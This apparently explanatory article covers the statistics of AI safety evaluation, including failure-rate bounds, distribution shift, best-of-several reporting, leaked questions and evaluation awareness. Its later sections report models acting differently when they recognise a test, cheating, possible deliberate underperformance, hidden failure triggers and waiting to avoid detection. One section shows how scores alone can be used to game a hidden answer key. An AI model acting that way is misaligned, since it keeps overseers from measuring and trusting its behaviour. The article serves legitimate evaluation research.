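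Jones and colleagues do not attach uncertainty ranges to their forecasts, and acknowledge that results from ten scores are sensitive to which queries the test contains. Even if the tail is exactly Gumbel, the slope from an efficient fit to ten values has a relative standard error of about 1/√10, or 32%. In the invented case, this error alone gives the forecast for 100,000 queries a 95% range of about 1% to 43%.

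The forecast also fails if the test doesn't contain the riskiest kind of query. Suppose one query in 100,000 is in a rare dialect in which the system fails half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none of these, in which case its ten highest scores can't reflect them. A million uses would include about ten such queries, and the system would almost certainly fail on at least one. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, to numbers of queries that the researchers could still check. They suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries, but a change in the shape of the tail beyond the tested range would go unnoticed. Separately, the forecast can fail if the inputs change after testing.

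### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

Each alternative to millions of random trials replaces data with an assumption about the system or its inputs.

| Method | Assumption in place of more data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean random trials | None about the system | Upper bound with a stated probability |
| Importance sampling | The test concentrates on all the important kinds of failure | Estimate; also a lower bound |
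| Multilevel splitting | The score rises gradually on the way to every important kind of failure | Estimate; any failure found proves that failures exist |
| Activation extrapolation | Parts of the activations are independent, or the score gap follows a normal curve | Estimate |
| ARC's method for random networks | The network is wide and its weights are random | Estimate, with proven accuracy on average over random weights |
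| Extreme-value forecast | The tail keeps the shape of the ten highest scores | Estimate |

The lower bound for importance sampling follows from Markov's inequality. An estimate that is never negative and is right on average has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true value. An evaluator who estimates a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 1 in 2 million, even if the test missed other kinds of failure. No similar rule gives an upper bound, because a missed kind of failure can make the true rate any number of times larger than the estimate.

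This makes a high estimate more useful than a low one. If an importance-sampling test estimates that a system will fail thousands of times in deployment, the developer has good reason to delay release. But if it estimates a failure rate of one in a billion after 10,000 runs, the developer still needs evidence that the test covered all the ways the system can fail.

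## Does the bound still hold in deployment, or after the score has been optimised?

Random trials bound the error only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose 5% of real uses are of kinds absent from the test, and the other 95% have the same mix as the test. If the invented system is right on 80% of the familiar uses, they contribute 76 percentage points to its overall accuracy. The unfamiliar uses can add between 0 and 5 points, so its accuracy in deployment is between 76% and 81%.

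Unfamiliar uses matter much more when the measured failure rate is low. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If about 5% of deployment uses are unfamiliar and the system fails on all of them, its failure rate could be about 5%, almost 170 times that bound. To guarantee a rate below 0.06%, the evaluator would have to know that unfamiliar uses make up no more than about 0.03% of deployment uses.

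### Bounding the effect of a shift

The mix of familiar uses can change as well. A general bound relies on the total variation distance, which Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. If this distance is τ, an analyst can pair test inputs with deployment inputs so that only a share τ of the pairs contain two different inputs. Identical inputs get the same average mark, and the marks for different inputs differ by at most 1, so

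|average in deployment − average in the test| ≤ τ.

With τ = 5%, a score of 80% could become anything from 75% to 85%. This range is wider than 76% to 81% because the unfamiliar uses might replace only questions the system gets right, or only ones it gets wrong.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty from the shift. With 160 right answers out of 200, Wilson's 95% interval is 73.9% to 85.0%. If 5% of uses are unfamiliar, the 95% interval widens to about 70% to 86%.

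After release, the evaluator can estimate the unfamiliar share from usage records. If reviewers find 50 unfamiliar cases in a random sample of 1,000, the upper end of the Wilson interval for the share is 6.5%. But they have to decide what counts as unfamiliar, and users may behave differently next year.

### Correcting for a different mix

If the mix of uses changes but no new kinds appear, the evaluator can correct the score by weighting the marks, as in importance sampling.

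Suppose half of the 200 questions are short and half are long, and the system correctly answers 90% of the short ones and 70% of the long ones. If 90% of users' questions are long, the weights are 0.2 for short questions (10% divided by 50%) and 1.8 for long ones (90% divided by 50%). The corrected accuracy is 72%. Its standard error is about 4.1 points instead of 2.8, because the estimate now depends mostly on the 100 long questions.

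The correction requires the right probability ratios. If only 70% of users' questions were long, the correct figure would be 76%. It also requires overlap between the two distributions. If 30% of real questions are about law but the test contains only one legal question, that question gets a weight of 60 and determines 30 points of the score. If the test contains no legal questions, reweighting can't correct for their absence. Questions in the same group must also be comparable, but a long exam question may be quite unlike a long email.

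Reweighting and total variation both work badly when every input changes slightly. If a customer's factory is a little darker than the test room, no image from the factory may be identical to one from the test room, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound allows any accuracy. The Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the inputs of one distribution must move to turn it into the other, is more useful here. Multiplying it by the Lipschitz constant of the system's expected mark gives a bound on the change in the average mark. If the images are 0.5 units darker and accuracy changes by at most 4 percentage points per unit, the average changes by at most 2 points.

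Nobody knows a useful Lipschitz constant for questions in ordinary language. The Wasserstein distance is also hard to estimate in high dimensions. Even two samples of n inputs from the same d-dimensional distribution are typically about n^(−1/d) apart, so a smaller shift is hard to detect.

A direct comparison with real use avoids these assumptions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared six models' success rates on a safety test about respecting warnings with those in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Adding the midpoint of that range to every test score would still have left the estimates for the models with the smallest and largest gaps wrong by 13.6 points.

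The test was more useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. The evidence is limited because the study had only six models and matched test cases to real ones approximately.

### Reporting the best of several versions

A score can also be too high because a developer tested several versions and published the best result. If K versions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the expected excess of the best score depends only on K and the standard error.

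| Versions tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Excess in the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 points |

The last column uses the standard error of 1.6 points for repeated runs on the same 200 questions. The system's benchmark accuracy is 79%, so the best of ten runs would score 81.4% on average. Chance in which questions were drawn affects all ten runs equally, so it doesn't add to this 2.4-point gain, but it still affects the published score.

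For 27 versions, the correct multiplier is 2.00, which makes the excess 30% larger than for ten. Messing gives a multiplier of 1.95 and says the excess is roughly 40% larger. In a simulation based on the ideology ratings, the best of ten configurations scored 0.26 too high on the scale from 1 to 5. Averaging over three graders reduced this excess by 30%, while averaging over eight prompts reduced it by only 12%, because graders caused most of the variation between configurations.

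The figure of 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, and that the leaderboard let some companies withhold scores they did not like. The researchers did not see the scores of Meta's variants, so the actual gain is unknown. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

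They also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that differed in quality, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. Part of even a 50-point gain may be real, because the developer may have picked a better variant. If 20 variants produce a gain of 50 points, their scores have a standard deviation of about 27. If each score has a standard error of 11, only about 8 of the 50 points come from error.

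However, a variant may be better only on that leaderboard. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a similar test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks.

An evaluator who knows how many versions the developer tried can widen the intervals so that all of them, including the winner's, hold together with 95% confidence. For ten versions, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.81, which widens the interval in the invented example from ±5.5 points to ±7.9. Testing only the winner on new questions is better still, because it also removes the advantage the winner got from questions that happened to suit it.

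### Reused and leaked questions

A developer who uses each score to decide what to try next can gain much more than one who picks from a fixed list. Suppose a test has 200 true-or-false questions with a hidden answer key, and the developer learns only total scores:

1. The developer submits 101 sheets of random answers. Their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.
2. The developer reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%. The sheets now average 52.8%.
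3. For each question, the developer gives the answer that most of the sheets contain.

The final sheet scores about 71% on this test, compared with about 59% for the best of the original sheets, but it would get only 50% on new questions. Few developers would do this deliberately, but repeatedly adjusting a prompt or training data to raise the same score exploits the same kind of information. An evaluator can find out how much this has raised the score by writing new questions by the same procedure and comparing the results.

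Leaked questions can inflate a score even without repeated testing. Suppose 20 of the 200 questions in the invented example appeared in the system's training data, and it got all 20 right from memory. Its other correct answers would be 140 out of 180, or 77.8%. With 60 leaked questions, the figure would be 71.4%. An evaluator who knows only how many questions leaked can use this calculation to get a lower limit on the score for the rest. But the leaked questions may also have taught the system to answer similar ones, so even the score on the rest may be too high.

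Keeping the questions secret prevents most leaks. PYMNTS reports that NIST's voluntary programme with hidden datasets will initially test models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Secrecy alone would not stop developers from using the method with random answer sheets, which needs only scores, so the programme must also limit how often they can resubmit. Nor does secrecy solve distribution shift, and NIST warns against assuming that early results predict performance across all real-world uses.

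### Systems that recognise a test

All these corrections assume that a system would treat the same task the same way in a test as in real use. A system may instead respond to cues that reveal a test, such as an unrealistic file or a suspiciously convenient tool. The test then measures average performance with the cues, while users get the average without them. Drawing more tasks at random doesn't help, because every sampled task comes with the cues.

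Researchers measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, in several ways. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) gave models simulated work as research assistants at an AI company and looked for unprompted mentions of testing. cheema (*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026) discusses results that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal activity. peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) added to a prompt a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark.

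| Source | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Telling test transcripts from real ones when asked | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Souly and colleagues | Unprompted mentions of testing | 13% to 17% of cases for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5; 27% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Infobae, on the six OpenAI models | Statements in the model's reasoning that it was in a test | 57% to 84% of test cases; 5% to 24% of real ones |
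| cheema | Audit transcripts where awareness appeared to shape a choice | 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| peralice | Cheating in one environment, without and with the added sentence | 34% and 7% for Claude Fable 5.2; 57% and 53% for Fable 5.1 |

These figures are not comparable with one another. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of A implies a total variation distance of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). For an AUROC of 0.89, the distance is at least 0.53, so the total variation bound for those transcripts allows the average mark to change by 53 points or more. This is a worst case, because a model that can recognise tests when asked may still behave the same way in both settings. The ratings also depended on which model had written the real transcripts. In a separate comparison of six models,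 the choice of model accounted for about 11% of the variance in the ratings.

Counts of how often a model mentions being tested have the opposite weakness. They can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. An evaluator therefore can't solve the problem by discarding the cases where the model mentions testing.

Recognising a test can change a system's behaviour in either direction, so an evaluator who knows only that a system recognised the test can't tell whether its score is too high or too low. Fable 5.2 cheated less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, so an obvious test would make it look more honest than it is. This is the table's most direct evidence of an effect, but it comes from one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The six OpenAI models, by contrast, respected warnings less often in the test than in real use. Infobae reports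 that attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when a model correctly guessed the purpose of the test, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a concern from Anthropic's 2026 risk report that models could also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities.

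### What black-box tests cannot separate

A black-box test examines only a system's inputs and outputs, so it cannot distinguish two systems that give the same answers throughout the test. Questions written after training can separate a system that has learned chemistry from one that has memorised the answer key. But they may not separate a system that is always safe from one that is safe only when it recognises a test, because the second may recognise the new questions as a test too.

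Srivastava turns this argument into a lower bound on error. Suppose a trigger makes one system fail, while another system is safe on every input and otherwise identical. The trigger occurs with probability ε in the test and δ in deployment. With m random test inputs, any method of estimating the failure rate in deployment has an expected error, for at least one of the two systems, of at least

(δ/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

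If the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in 5% of real uses, a test of 10,000 inputs has a 90% chance of missing it. The two systems fail in 0% and 5% of real uses, so the formula gives an expected error of at least 1.1 percentage points. A slightly tighter version of the proof raises this minimum to 2.3. The same problem can arise without deception, as in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in tests but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

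Evaluators can also choose inputs they suspect will cause failures, such as snowy roads. This works less well if someone has deliberately hidden the trigger for a failure, such as a secret password. Srivastava shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient black-box test can reliably detect certain triggers of this kind.

The argument proves only that such systems are possible, and it assumes that the evaluator has no data from deployment. If a system fails on 5% of real uses, a random sample of 60 uses has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. OpenAI approximates such a sample by having new models continue real conversations with identifying details removed. But for tasks that involve tools, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the task is a test. Evaluators need other evidence about failures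 that are very rare or too harmful to allow even once.

More realistic tests can also help. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On ordinary programming tasks, even the best model picked out the simulated session from a pair only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models could still tell that scenarios offering a chance to sabotage safety research were simulated. Souly and colleagues point out that the test remains representative if the same tasks would look equally suspicious in real use. They found no sabotage, but acknowledge that a model might wait until it was highly confident it would not be caught.

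A model's internal activity can provide evidence that is missing from its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that they act on it. Srivastava calculates how many samples are enough to estimate the failure rate in deployment with an imperfect detector of the trigger. The number depends on the detector's sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, about 62,000 samples are enough for an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence. The evaluator in this calculation can also use samples from deployment, so part of the advantage over black-box testing may come from better data rather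 than from access to the model's internals.
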